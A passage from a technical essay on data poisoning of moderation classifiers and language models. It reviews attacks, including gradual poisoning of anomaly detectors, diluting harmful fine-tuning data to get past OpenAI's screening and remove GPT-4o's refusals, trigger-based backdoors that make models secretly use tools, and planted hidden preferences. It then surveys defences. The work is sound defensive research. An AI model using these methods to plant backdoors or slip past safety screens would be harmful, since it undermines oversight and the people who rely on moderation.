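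Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tried this on data from Abilene, a network with 12 hubs. Before poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. When the attacker added an average of 4% to the traffic on the targeted links for a week, the miss rate doubled, and with 10% extra traffic it rose to 24%. In a slower version, the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week, and after three weeks a flood had a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

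According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, slow attacks need much less junk traffic and take only moderately longer. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) assumes that the operator retrains every week, after removing any anomalies the detector has found. This filter works like Kloft and Laskov's radius and has the same weakness, since junk traffic that the current detector accepts stays in the training data.

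Spreading the poisoning over many rounds of retraining helped the attacker far more here than it would against Kloft and Laskov's detector. This is probably because PCA is based on variance, which depends on squared deviations, so a few large swings can have a disproportionate influence. The ceiling of v/(1 − v) was derived for averages, and other learning methods may not have a similar one. The defence in *Antidote* replaces variance with a median-based measure, which extreme values affect much less, and poisoning then had little effect.

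### Neural detectors

Neural networks at first looked harder to shift with poisoned data. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error signals an anomaly. The data came from a small water treatment plant built for research. In a typical attack, a hacked sensor reports a low water level in a full tank, so that the tank overflows. The poison was a series of false readings that moved gradually towards those the attacker planned to send.

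Only four of the ten attacks got past the retrained detector, and the researchers had to make those smaller first. One of the four needed no poison, because the reduced attack already got past the clean detector. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and a stricter alarm threshold stopped the other.

Later work largely reversed this finding, so it is no longer safe to assume that neural detectors resist gradual poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (December 2020), the simpler of two methods succeeded in 25 of 28 tests, which covered seven of the attacks and four input lengths, and needed between one and 39 poisoned sequences. However, the researchers now simulated the attacks by altering normal readings instead of using the recorded attack data, so the targets may have been easier. In *Practical Evaluation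 of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues succeeded with all four attacks they tried on a simulated chemical plant, which reacted to the false readings as a real one would.

These successes depended on detailed knowledge of the detector. When Kravchik and colleagues prepared poison for an autoencoder and used it on a different type of network, it failed in all 70 tests. The poison lowered the second network's error on the attack by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack. An outsider guessing how a platform's classifier works would face the same difficulty, although the misogyny study by Enneifer and colleagues found that poison could transfer between text classifiers.

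Using two detectors made poisoning much harder because either one could raise the alarm. One attack on artificial data took eight poisoned sequences to defeat one detector and five to defeat the other, but 62 to defeat both together. A platform whose fast classifier decides what a slower model sees gets this benefit only if it also sends the slower model some of the posts that the fast classifier accepts.

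### From sensor readings to posts

These experiments are only analogies for moderation, because they involve network traffic and machinery rather than posts. The most important difference is that the detectors have no examples labelled "harmful". They compare new data only with data they accepted earlier, so if the accepted data shifts, nothing outside the system corrects it. A moderation classifier also learns from reviewers who apply a written policy, and their labels don't change just because the model has. A platform loses some of this protection if it treats every published, unreported post as an example of acceptable content, or if it fills a language model's prompt with its own past decisions.

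Posts are also harder to change gradually than sensor readings. An attacker can raise a reported water level a millimetre at a time, but there may be no intermediate version of a slur with only one meaning. Harassment that ranges from teasing to open abuse offers many more intermediate steps, and reviewers are more likely to disagree about where in that range the rule begins to apply.

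## What benign examples do in an attack

Most posts in a moderation training set are benign, even during an attack. They sometimes dilute the poison, so the attack gets weaker as the rest of the dataset grows. They can also hide an attack or keep its effects narrow, and in some attacks the benign examples are themselves the poison.

| Role | Who supplies the examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | The attacker | The poisoned examples, or the account behind them, attract less notice |
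| Contrast | The attacker or honest contributors | The model changes its verdicts only on the target |
| Poison | The attacker | Correctly labelled posts make similar harmful posts look acceptable |
| Resistance | Honest contributors | The model keeps its old verdict on the target |

One example can have several of these effects. A benign comment about football does almost nothing to protect a classifier's decisions about harassment, but it helps keep its decisions about football normal, which makes the attack harder to notice.

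### Hiding poison in a batch

Some checks accept or reject a whole batch of training data at once. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested one at OpenAI, which lets customers fine-tune its models, or train them further, on their own data. OpenAI's screen rejected a set of harmful examples uploaded alone, but accepted the same examples when they made up 2% of an otherwise benign dataset (100 of 5,000 examples). GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful test requests before training on the mixed data and only 4% afterwards.

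The researchers had altered these harmful examples to make the model more likely to comply, and they altered the test requests in the same way. They also tried mixtures without the alteration, using three kinds of unwanted material at four poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%. OpenAI checked the data before training and the finished model afterwards:

| Material mixed in | Model | Rejected before training | Rejected after training | Accepted |
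|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | GPT-4o mini | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Answers to harmful requests | GPT-4o | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Politically biased answers | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Politically biased answers | GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first check stopped one of 24 poisoned datasets. The second stopped every model trained on unaltered answers to harmful requests, so diluting the poison with benign examples wasn't enough to get those models through. The second check was inconsistent, however. It blocked three of six models whose training data contained no poison. It also blocked GPT-4o after training on harmless book excerpts but accepted it when political bias made up 0.5% of the mixture.

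Bowen and colleagues suspect that the first check rejects a dataset only if it flags enough of the examples, and that a stricter limit would reject too many honest customers. Let p be the share of poisoned examples, d the share of those that the screen flags, and f the share of benign examples that it flags by mistake. It then flags

pd + (1 − p)f

of the whole dataset. With d = 90% and f = 3% (figures chosen for illustration), it flags 90% of a purely harmful dataset but only 4.7% of one that is 2% harmful. A clean dataset would get 3%, and a clean collection of crime fiction might well get more than 4.7%.

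Benign examples protect harmful ones in this way only if the service accepts or rejects all the examples together. If it removed each flagged example and kept the rest, the benign examples would not protect the harmful ones, and about 10 of the 100 harmful examples would remain.

Spot checks have a similar weakness. If poisoned examples make up 2% of a batch, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. If they make up 0.1%, even a reviewer who reads 500 has about a 61% chance of missing them all. An attacker who uploads a dataset as a customer has to supply the benign examples that hide the poisoned ones, but on a social platform most of them come from other users' posts in the same batches.

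Bowen and colleagues published the conference version in 2025, but they tested OpenAI's screening as it was in 2024. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how its checks worked, so they inferred this from what got through. The checks were also changing quickly. OpenAI began screening uploaded data when it opened GPT-4 to fine-tuning in November 2023, and a team that included two of the same researchers got past the screen the next month. OpenAI added the check on finished models with GPT-4o mini in July 2024. The acceptance figures are therefore a poor guide to any current service, but the arithmetic of dilution still applies to a screen that judges whole batches.

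### Building a good record

Benign contributions can also make their source look trustworthy. Suppose a platform ignores users whose reports are right less than 90% of the time. An attacker can then make one false report for every nine accurate ones, so 70 false reports require 630 accurate ones. The accurate reports take little skill, because the attacker can report obvious spam.

This works only if the platform acts on some reports without reviewing them. A reviewer who reads every report can reject the false ones even if the sender has a good record. The attacker's 630 accurate reports also help the platform remove content that breaks its rules.

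A dishonest annotator gets the same protection with less effort. If one kind of harassment makes up 1% of the posts in the queue, an annotator can mislabel every one of them, label everything else correctly and still be right 99% of the time, which is better than many honest annotators will do. Scoring annotators separately on each topic would reveal the pattern, but slowly, because only about two of every 200 test items drawn at random from the queue would concern that kind of harassment.

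### Keeping the change narrow

An attacker who plants a backdoor needs the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Suppose someone tunes a classifier only on posts that contain the trigger and are labeled "acceptable". The classifier could fit this data equally well by learning to accept posts with the trigger or by learning to accept every post. If it accepted every post, the problem would be obvious within hours of release.

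Benign posts without the trigger can't on their own stop a classifier from learning to accept everything, because they are labelled acceptable, just like the poisoned posts. The training set also needs correctly labelled harmful posts without the trigger. Ordinary moderation data contains both kinds, so an outsider who poisons a platform's training set doesn't have to supply them.

*SilentCall* (2026) measured the effect in a language model that operates software tools. The backdoor made the model secretly use a tool when the trigger appeared. Across 161 training runs, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. The benign examples kept the hidden behaviour tied to the trigger, and the backdoor stopped being hidden if the poisoned examples outnumbered them. The attacker therefore needed a minimum number of poisoned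 examples but could not use more of them than there were benign ones without exposing the backdoor.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones made a backdoor stronger. When the training set was held at a fixed size, the backdoor was strongest at intermediate shares of poison and nearly absent when all the data was poisoned. According to the paper, a model trained only on poisoned examples tends to associate the unwanted behaviour with the task as a whole, while clean examples of the same task teach it that the behaviour depends on the trigger. The effect was largest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format.

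When Souly and colleagues tested their poisoned models with phrases that looked similar to the trigger, the models behaved normally. In Khan and Abusaqer's image experiments, backdoors barely affected ordinary accuracy. At least 80% of the training images were clean, which was evidently enough to teach the ordinary task. Clean data can therefore keep a model's overall accuracy steady even though the model fails on inputs that contain the trigger.

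### Correctly labelled posts as poison

In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. The attack exploits the words, names or tone that harmless and harmful posts can share.

Correct labels do not protect a model from poisoning, as the earlier word filter example shows. Seventy posts labeled "acceptable" lowered a term's score from 0.80 to 0.35. The filter calculates the score the same way whether the labels are true or false, so seventy harmless posts containing the term would lower it by the same amount. A reviewer could agree with every label and approve the whole set.

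Barreno and colleagues had described this attack by 2010, using the example of a spammer who sends harmless messages before a campaign. They note that the attack is easier for a spammer with many versions of the sales pitch, because it needs to work for only one of them.

*Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009) had already demonstrated three attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes. One of them, pseudospam, is a clean-label attack that gets spam into the victim's inbox. The chapter's best-known result is that controlling 1% of the spam training messages was enough to make the filter useless. That figure is not the share an attacker must control to get spam delivered.

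Such an attack skews the mix of examples. Suppose half the posts containing a certain nickname are harassment. A fair sample might have 50 harmful posts and 50 acceptable ones, and a model that can't tell them apart would learn a 50% probability of harassment. If an attacker adds 150 harmless posts with the nickname, only 50 of the 250 posts are harmful, and the model learns 20%. The sample may be accurate at the time, since the attacker did publish those posts, but it becomes misleading once the attacker stops posting them.

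Barreno and colleagues expected the attack to be harder when a message contains words that are highly typical of spam. In the word filter, a term found in 40 of 1,000 harmful posts and in no acceptable ones would need 42 harmless posts to bring its score below 0.50, only 10 more than the term in the earlier example. The main difficulty is writing posts that contain the term and that a careful reviewer would call acceptable. For a slur with only one meaning, the attacker may have to rely on quotations, news reports and complaints from its victims.

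A model that processes whole sentences has a better chance of telling those uses apart. Barreno and colleagues give a simpler example, in which text that imitates the word pairs in real messages can fool a filter based on single words but not one based on three-word sequences. They leave open whether more complex models are safer in general.

Neural networks can also be attacked this way. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) made image classifiers misjudge a chosen picture by adding correctly labelled pictures of frogs to the training data. When they trained the whole network, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images to work reliably. They point out that an attacker could leave such images on the web for a data collector to find. The attack is easier with images than with text, because someone can change many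 pixels slightly without changing what a person sees, while a changed word is usually visible.

*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) adapts the idea to text. Annotators label its poisoned examples correctly, but a model classifies them as the opposite class. The correct label therefore produces a large error during training, much as a false label would, and shifts the model's score more than a label the model already predicted.

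Using correct labels makes an attack weaker. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, correctly labelled examples caused far fewer errors than the same number of falsely labelled ones.

Clean-label poison resembles some of a moderation team's most useful training data, such as harmless posts with reclaimed slurs or jokes between friends that a classifier wrongly flags. Training on these posts reduces false positives, so removing them all would bring those errors back. A better remedy is to add harmful posts that use the same words, so that the model has to learn the difference instead of relying on the words alone.

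### Honest examples that contradict the attack

An example from an honest user counters an attack only if it trains the model against what the attacker is teaching it. If the attacker wants the model to allow a certain kind of harassment, the examples that counter the attack are mostly posts containing that harassment, labelled "harmful". Benign posts on the same topic, even from honest users, can make the model more likely to allow the harassment.

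A few hundred honest examples can be enough to counter an attack. In the earlier case of 40 honest examples against 70 poisoned ones, another 240 honest examples would raise the model's probability of harm from 36% to 80%. Expert reviewers at Meta produce a few hundred labels a week, so this would take them roughly a week, but the platform first has to know which kind of post needs the labels.

Backdoors are harder to resist because correctly labelled examples counteract them only if they contain the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately add such examples, and if the trigger is rare enough, none will appear in the training data by chance. Thousands of correctly labelled posts without the trigger may only teach the model to confine its errors to posts that contain it.

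### Whether the count or the share matters

These differences help answer whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the dataset, a question on which published experiments have seemingly conflicting results.

Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents. About 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The attack worked about equally well when the researchers trained two of the smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

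A further test used a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into each training step, perhaps because the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor.

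*SilentCall* also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 reliably produced the hidden tool use, and success became common only from about 1,000. A high share of poisoned data could not make up for a low count, since 750 examples were near the lower limit even when they made up 49% of the data.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. They wanted to give a language model a hidden bias in favour of a chosen target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They told a "teacher" model to love the target and to answer ordinary questions briefly. Then they removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it, using about 100 search patterns for each target and a language model that checked each answer three times. The short answers that remained looked harmless.

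A different model trained on these answers still picked up the preference. The researchers measured this by asking the model 50 versions of a question about its favourite, such as its favourite religion, and counting how often it named the target. To separate the effect of the number of poisoned answers from the effect of their share, they mixed in clean answers. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, so doubling the number of poisoned answers did not strengthen the effect when their share stayed at 40%.

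| Experiment | Training stage | Goal | Measure | What mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, first test | From scratch | Gibberish after a trigger | How unpredictable the text becomes | Count |
| Souly and colleagues, safety test | Fine-tuning | Answer harmful requests after a trigger | Share of such requests answered | Count |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Secret tool use after a trigger | Share of attempts that succeed | Count |
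| Draganov and colleagues | Fine-tuning | A general preference, no trigger | How often the model names the target | Share |

The training stage can't explain the disagreement, because the number of poisoned examples also mattered in two of the fine-tuning experiments. The attack's goal may explain it better, since all the experiments in which the number mattered used a trigger, while the one in which the share of poisoned examples mattered did not.

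A commenter on the researchers' blog post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, suggested that clean data doesn't train a model to unlearn a backdoor because it doesn't contain the rare trigger. But if an attacker wants to shift the model's behaviour everywhere, every clean example would show the old behaviour and pull the model back towards it.

The simple formula for competing labels leads to the same conclusion. If a model can't distinguish m honest examples from k poisoned ones, the poison's weight in the result is k/(m + k). With 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers, the weight is 40%, and it stays at 40% if both numbers double. With a rare trigger, m is effectively zero and the weight is 100% however much other data there is, so the attack depends only on whether k is large enough for the model to learn the rule. The formula describes labels rather than preferences,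 so the match with Phantom Transfer is only an analogy.

Another explanation is that the poison in Phantom Transfer was very faint. Each poisoned answer carried only a trace of the preference, whereas the backdoor examples showed the unwanted behaviour openly. The model may need a high concentration of faint signals to learn the pattern, with or without a trigger. Answers to open-ended questions, which leave a writer more freedom, were much more potent. A set of 5,000 led the model to name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for the same number of answers to moderately open questions.

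The attack worked much better when the researchers combined poisoned answers to open-ended questions with poisoned answers to narrow factual ones than when the factual answers were clean. This result doesn't decide between the two explanations. The clean answers may have counteracted the poisoning, as another commenter suspected, or even the poisoned factual answers may have carried some of the preference.

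Draganov and colleagues also built a version in which mentions of Ronald Reagan triggered the fondness for Catholicism. This version could have separated the two explanations, but they trained it on only one mixture, with 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. An experiment that varied count and share independently, using the same faint poison with and without a trigger, would be more informative than demonstrating either result again.

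The two studies also tested very different ranges of clean data. Souly and colleagues varied the amount by a factor of 100, while the most direct comparison in Phantom Transfer varies it by a factor of two. That comparison also uses a share of poison that no outsider is likely to reach in a whole platform's data. The poisoning study by Bowen and colleagues can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share, because every dataset had 5,000 examples and the two always rose together.

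### What follows for a moderation classifier

None of these experiments trained a moderation classifier, so the conclusion is inferred from how the attack works. To guard against a backdoor, a platform should focus on the number of poisoned examples, since a large dataset offers little protection. There is no reliable figure for the minimum number an attacker needs. It was about 250 documents in one experiment and about 1,000 examples in another, and *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* acknowledges that researchers can't yet predict it for a given goal.

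For normalisation without a trigger, the share of poisoned examples probably matters more. The relevant share is the attacker's portion of the examples about the same kind of post, as with the v/(1 − v) ceiling on gradual poisoning. If a training set of a million contains 70 poisoned posts, correctly labelling another 240 examples of the targeted harassment barely changes the overall poisoning rate, but it could restore the model's correct verdict.

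## Finding poisoned examples before training

Checking incoming data can keep poisoned examples out of the training set, or at least show a platform which kind of post needs more correct labels. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these checks from defences that act during training and from those that test or repair the finished model.

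Developers can check an example for poisoning by looking at where it came from, whether its label is right, what it resembles, or how it affects a model trained on it.

### Origin records and contribution limits

An origin record shows which account wrote a post, which address it came from, how it entered the dataset and who or what labelled it. Once a platform has identified a bad account by other means, it can use these records to find everything else that account contributed and train without it. Hershkovitz wants government agencies to require such records when they build a dataset, not only when they deploy a model, and warns that screening tools struggle with poisoned examples designed to look valid. Honest contributors lose some privacy, since the platform has to keep the link between a post and its author for as long as it trains on the post.

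Bursztein advises platforms to make sure that a small group of users or addresses can't supply a large share of the training data. A platform can cap the number of examples from each source, or use decaying weights, so that each further example from the same source counts for less. He gives no formula, but a simple one would count the first example fully and each later one 90% as much as the one before. However many examples a source sends, their total weight then stays below

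1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... = 10

In the earlier word filter, 70 poisoned posts lowered a term's score from 0.80 to 0.35. With these weights, the result depends on how many accounts the posts come from:

| Source of the 70 posts | Total weight | Score of the term |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 10 | 0.67 |
| Seven accounts, ten posts each | 46 | 0.43 |
| Seventy accounts, one post each | 70 | 0.35 |

Limits therefore work against a few busy accounts but not against a large network of accounts that are each less active. The webmail study described earlier found 1.1 million accounts that spammers may have controlled.

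A limit on each source's share of the whole dataset gives rare topics little protection. In a set of a million examples, a limit of 0.01% still lets one account supply 100 posts, which could be a fifth of all the examples with a particular slang term. The platform could set a separate limit for each term, but this can exclude much of what small communities write. If 20 people write all the posts with a term, a limit of 2% each would discard at least 60% of them.

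Limits on IP addresses have a similar drawback, because a university or mobile network may put thousands of honest users behind one address. Annotators are even harder to limit, since in a team of ten with three labels per post, each person labels 30% of the posts on average.

### Asking more reviewers

Repeated labelling tests whether other people would give a post the same label. It works well against a dishonest annotator or a wrongly accepted false report, provided the new reviewers can't see the first label and have no connection to the person who chose it. If the same language model supplies both labels, their agreement is very little evidence that the label is correct.

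The main difficulty in finding poisoned labels is that honest reviewers also disagree. Suppose a platform relabels 10,000 posts on a contentious topic, and an attacker has flipped the original labels on 70 of them. If the new reviewers reject every false label but also 10% of the honest ones, they will dispute 70 poisoned posts and 993 honest ones. Deleting every disputed post would remove about 14 honest examples for each poisoned one, and many of the honest examples would be borderline posts, which are the most useful for training the classifier.

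It is better to keep the disputed posts and ask more people to label them, but this is slow. At 300 labels a week, a team of expert reviewers would need about eight months for the first round alone. Further opinions also help less than one might expect, because a post that divides two reviewers often divides the next two as well.

Relabelling doesn't help against correctly labelled poison. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested a comparable case with a malware detector that took its labels from antivirus scanners. The researchers slightly altered harmless apps to serve as poison and submitted them to the scanners. When the scanners labelled the original app harmless, they gave the altered version the same label 89% of the time. A person who judges only whether an item is harmful would have the same problem.

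### Searching for suspicious clusters

Poisoned posts usually have to resemble the posts they are meant to protect, so they tend to form groups. A platform can search for posts that are similar in meaning but have an unexpected label, or for similar posts from accounts that signed up together or share addresses. These signs are stronger in combination. Fifty similar posts may just be a meme, but they are worth reviewing if they all come from week-old accounts and their labels contradict those on older examples.

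Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, turned the idea into three measurements for each training example:

- how close it is to the boundary between the two classes
- how far it is from its nearest neighbours with the same label and with the opposite label
- how far it is from the centre of its own class and of the other class

They tested the measurements on 3,626 emails after relabelling some of the spam in the training set as legitimate, at poisoning rates from 2% to 11%. Because deleting suspicious examples would also remove honest ones, they kept all the data and trained several models on separate parts of it. In the best version, most of the suspicious examples went to one model, which the others could outvote.

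The best version of the defence raised average recall by only about two percentage points, from 80.4% with an ordinary model. Removing exactly the poisoned examples, which is possible only in an experiment, would have raised it to 87.4%. At poisoning rates of 5% or less, which are more realistic for a platform, the defence did slightly worse on average than no defence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs for the measurements separately for each attack, but a platform wouldn't know which attack to expect.

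Searches that compare neighbours can also flag the wrong examples when most are poisoned, which matters for normalisation. In the earlier case of 40 honest examples and 70 poisoned ones, about 64% of the examples of that kind are poisoned. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, most of a post's neighbours will have the attacker's label, and the search will flag the honest examples as outliers. The check works best while poisoned examples are still a minority among similar posts, so a platform should run it on each new batch against older data that it has reason to trust.

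Deleting examples that look odd also removes a lot of clean data. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) cites a defence for images that deletes examples whose neighbours have a different label. The defence removed up to 4.3% of the clean data on average, which would be about 43,000 examples in a clean set of a million.

### When honest data look like poison

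Posts in a minority dialect can show every sign of poisoning that a cluster search checks for. They contain words that are rare elsewhere, they come from a small group of connected accounts, and their labels may contradict the rest of the data. For example, a word that is an insult in most posts can be a friendly greeting in that community. Reviewers who don't speak the dialect may then dispute the correct labels, which would seem to confirm the poisoning. A campaign of appeals by users who have reclaimed a slur would look much the same.

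Poor results on a dialect are ambiguous evidence of poisoning too. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that label flipping typically lowers accuracy on the inputs or classes it affects. But a classifier can also do badly on a dialect because its training data contained few examples of that dialect, or because the people labelling the examples misunderstood them.

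A low overall false alarm rate can hide a high rate in a single dialect. Suppose a check discards 30% of the posts in a dialect that makes up 1% of the training set. This adds only 0.3 percentage points to the overall share of discarded posts. But if 40 of the dialect's posts show one kind of harassment and are correctly labelled, the check will remove about 12 of them. If 70 poisoned examples that label the same harassment as harmless survive the check, the model's estimated probability that such posts are harmful would fall from 36% (40 of 110) to 29% (28 of 98), so the check would have helped the attacker. Platforms should measure false alarms separately for each dialect and have someone who speaks it review suspicious posts before deleting them.

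An attacker could also trigger false alarms on purpose. Hammoudeh and Lowd discuss this risk for their own defence and suggest limiting how much data it can delete before a person has to investigate.

### Reject on negative impact

A platform can measure whether training on an example makes the model worse, rather than whether the example looks strange. Nelson and colleagues proposed this check in 2008, along with the dictionary attack it was meant to stop. The attack emails were full of dictionary words and correctly labelled as spam, so training on them taught the SpamBayes filter to associate everyday words with spam. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, one version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

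The defence, called "reject on negative impact", evaluates each new message in five steps:

1. Draw 20 messages from the existing pool for training and 50 for testing.
2. Train a filter on the 20 messages and count its errors on the 50.
3. Add the new message to the 20, train again and count the errors again.
4. Repeat this with five different draws and average the change in errors.
5. Reject the message if it causes too many extra errors.

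The training sets are tiny so that one message has a visible effect. Each dictionary message caused the filter to correctly classify an average of at least 6.8 fewer legitimate emails, compared with at most 4.4 fewer for each ordinary spam message. Any cut-off between those figures let the defence catch every dictionary message without a false alarm.

The experiment used only 120 ordinary messages and 15 trials for each of seven versions of the attack. All the ordinary messages were spam, so the experiment didn't measure how often the check would reject unusual but legitimate mail. It does show that correct labels don't always keep an attack from being detected, because the check measures the damage an email does, and the dictionary emails did a lot of damage.

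The same defence failed against what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, which tries to make the filter block one particular email that the victim hasn't received yet. Such an attack barely changes how the filter classifies existing mail, so testing on that mail may not reveal it.

Narrow normalisation can escape detection in the same way. If the targeted harassment makes up 0.1% of posts, there is only a 22% chance that five test sets of 50 posts each will include any of it. A single poisoned post may also do too little damage to detect in a model of realistic size. In the word filter, the first of the 70 poisoned posts lowers the term's score only from 0.80 to 0.78, which may not change any verdict. Each post could pass on its own, although together they lower the score to 0.35.

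*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes a version of the check that tests each example's effect on one known mistake instead of on general accuracy. This version requires knowing the mistake beforehand, and it can still miss poisoned examples that work only in combination. A platform could instead build a test set for each kind of harm its rules cover and evaluate all the posts from one account or cluster together. This would show the combined effect of the 70 posts only if the platform had grouped them correctly and had a test set for the right kind of harassment.

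The check also takes a lot of computation because the number of models to train grows with the number of examples. With five draws per example, a million examples require five million training runs. At one second per run, that would take 58 days on one machine, and neural networks usually take much longer to train. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) still lists the method among the defences against poisoning, along with outlier detection and small trusted datasets.

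### Influence scores as a defence

Influence scores estimate how much each training example affects a verdict, without a separate training run for each one. The platform must still train a trial model first, then compute the scores, remove or relabel suspicious examples, and train again.

Some defences can be used without knowing the attacker's goal. They estimate how much training on an example affects the model's error on that same example. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) explains that a high "self-influence" suggests an outlier, such as a mislabelled example. But a correctly labelled post in a rare dialect can also be an outlier, and poisoned posts that resemble one another may not stand out.

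Other defences start from known bad cases and trace them back to the training data. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, hid 97 harmful examples from one dataset, or 65 from another, among about 41,700 conversations for tuning a language model. The harmful examples made up roughly 0.2% of the data, though the paper gives a figure of under 0.025%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. A moderation model first flagged fewer than 200 suspicious conversations, which people checked by hand. The researchers then ranked all the training data by its influence on the confirmed cases.

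This ranking found harmful examples better than existing moderation models did, by up to 7.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall. But the method is harder to use when a platform suspects poisoning. If the platform's own moderation model has learned to accept a kind of harassment, that model won't flag examples of that harassment to use as a starting point. The platform would have to get them from another model or from confirmed user complaints.

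Influence scores are now practical to compute for larger models. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses them to find toxic training examples for models with billions of parameters, then penalises the model for learning from those examples instead of just deleting them.

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (2026, revised from a 2025 paper), Li tried to find poisoned examples without knowing the trigger. Li recreated the attack by Wan and colleagues, in which falsely labelled examples taught a language model to treat texts containing a certain name as positive. The defence computes each training example's influence on some test texts, then reverses the meaning of those texts and computes the influence again. A clean example's influence should also reverse. If an example's influence stays strong and keeps the same direction, the model may be reacting to a trigger instead of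 the meaning.

Using only one way of reversing the texts, the method flagged 653 examples, of which only 23 were poisoned. Its precision was therefore 3.5%, with about 27 clean examples lost for each poisoned one. Li also chose the 100 test texts with the most poison keywords, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the trigger.

Combining six ways of changing the texts worked much better on a set of 1,000 examples, 33 of them poisoned:

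| Rule for flagging an example | Poisoned examples found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Its influence varies a lot between changes | 100% | 66% |
| Several kinds of change make it look suspicious | 91% | 100% |

The results in the second row imply that the method misjudged only three examples in 1,000, an accuracy of 99.7%, but the paper reports an accuracy of 95.0%. On a different model, a simpler version of the method found all the poisoned examples, but with a precision of only 5.9%. Since 5% of the data was poisoned, that is hardly better than choosing at random. Processing 1,000 examples with a small language model took up to four hours on one graphics processor. If the time grew in proportion, a million examples could take over five months.

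Li also tested an older suggestion to remove the examples on which the model has the largest error. None of the 1,000 examples with the largest errors was poisoned. By the end of training, a model may have learned the poisoned examples so well that they no longer produce large errors.

### Pruning in sexism detection

Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*, worked with a classifier much closer to moderation, but their "influence scores" measure something else, namely how hard an example is for the model to learn. One of the scores is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer early in training:

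‖predicted probabilities − label‖

A post scores 0.14 if the model gives its label a probability of 90%, and 1.27 if the probability is 10%. A newly flipped label would often get a high score, so removing the hardest examples, which score highest, might remove some of the poisoned ones.

The researchers trained a model on 9,541 posts, 1,269 of them sexist, and removed the hardest posts from both classes. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two classes:

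| Test data | Nothing removed | 15% removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out posts from the same dataset | 73.4 | 78.4 | 70.3 |
| EXIST | 40.5 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| EDOS | 53.4 | 60.9 | 57.0 |
| HateCheck, posts about women | 46.5 | 52.8 | 46.4 |

Removing 15% of the data improved the results on all four test sets, although the gain on HateCheck was not statistically significant. A platform can therefore sometimes delete a lot of data without making its classifier worse, but nobody had poisoned this data, so the result doesn't show that pruning stops an attack.

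The filter also removed useful examples. Many of the hardest non-sexist posts had correct labels. People had written them by changing a few words in a sexist post to make it acceptable, so that classifiers would learn not to rely on words like "women". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that pruning may also remove subtle or rare kinds of sexism. That would help an attacker who wanted the classifier to miss a rare kind.

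### When the defender doesn't know the target

Hammoudeh and Lowd tried to find both the poisoned examples and the item they were meant to protect. A few poisoned examples can change a verdict only if each has a strong influence on it. The verdict on an attacked item should therefore depend on an unusual group of very influential training examples, whereas the verdict on an ordinary item depends on many weak ones.

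Standard influence scores can miss this group. TracIn, the method described earlier, multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test item, so an example that the model has already learned well gets a low score because its gradient is short. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide by the lengths of both gradients, which leaves only how well their directions agree:

influence of z on z′ = Σ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(wᵢ, z), ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′))

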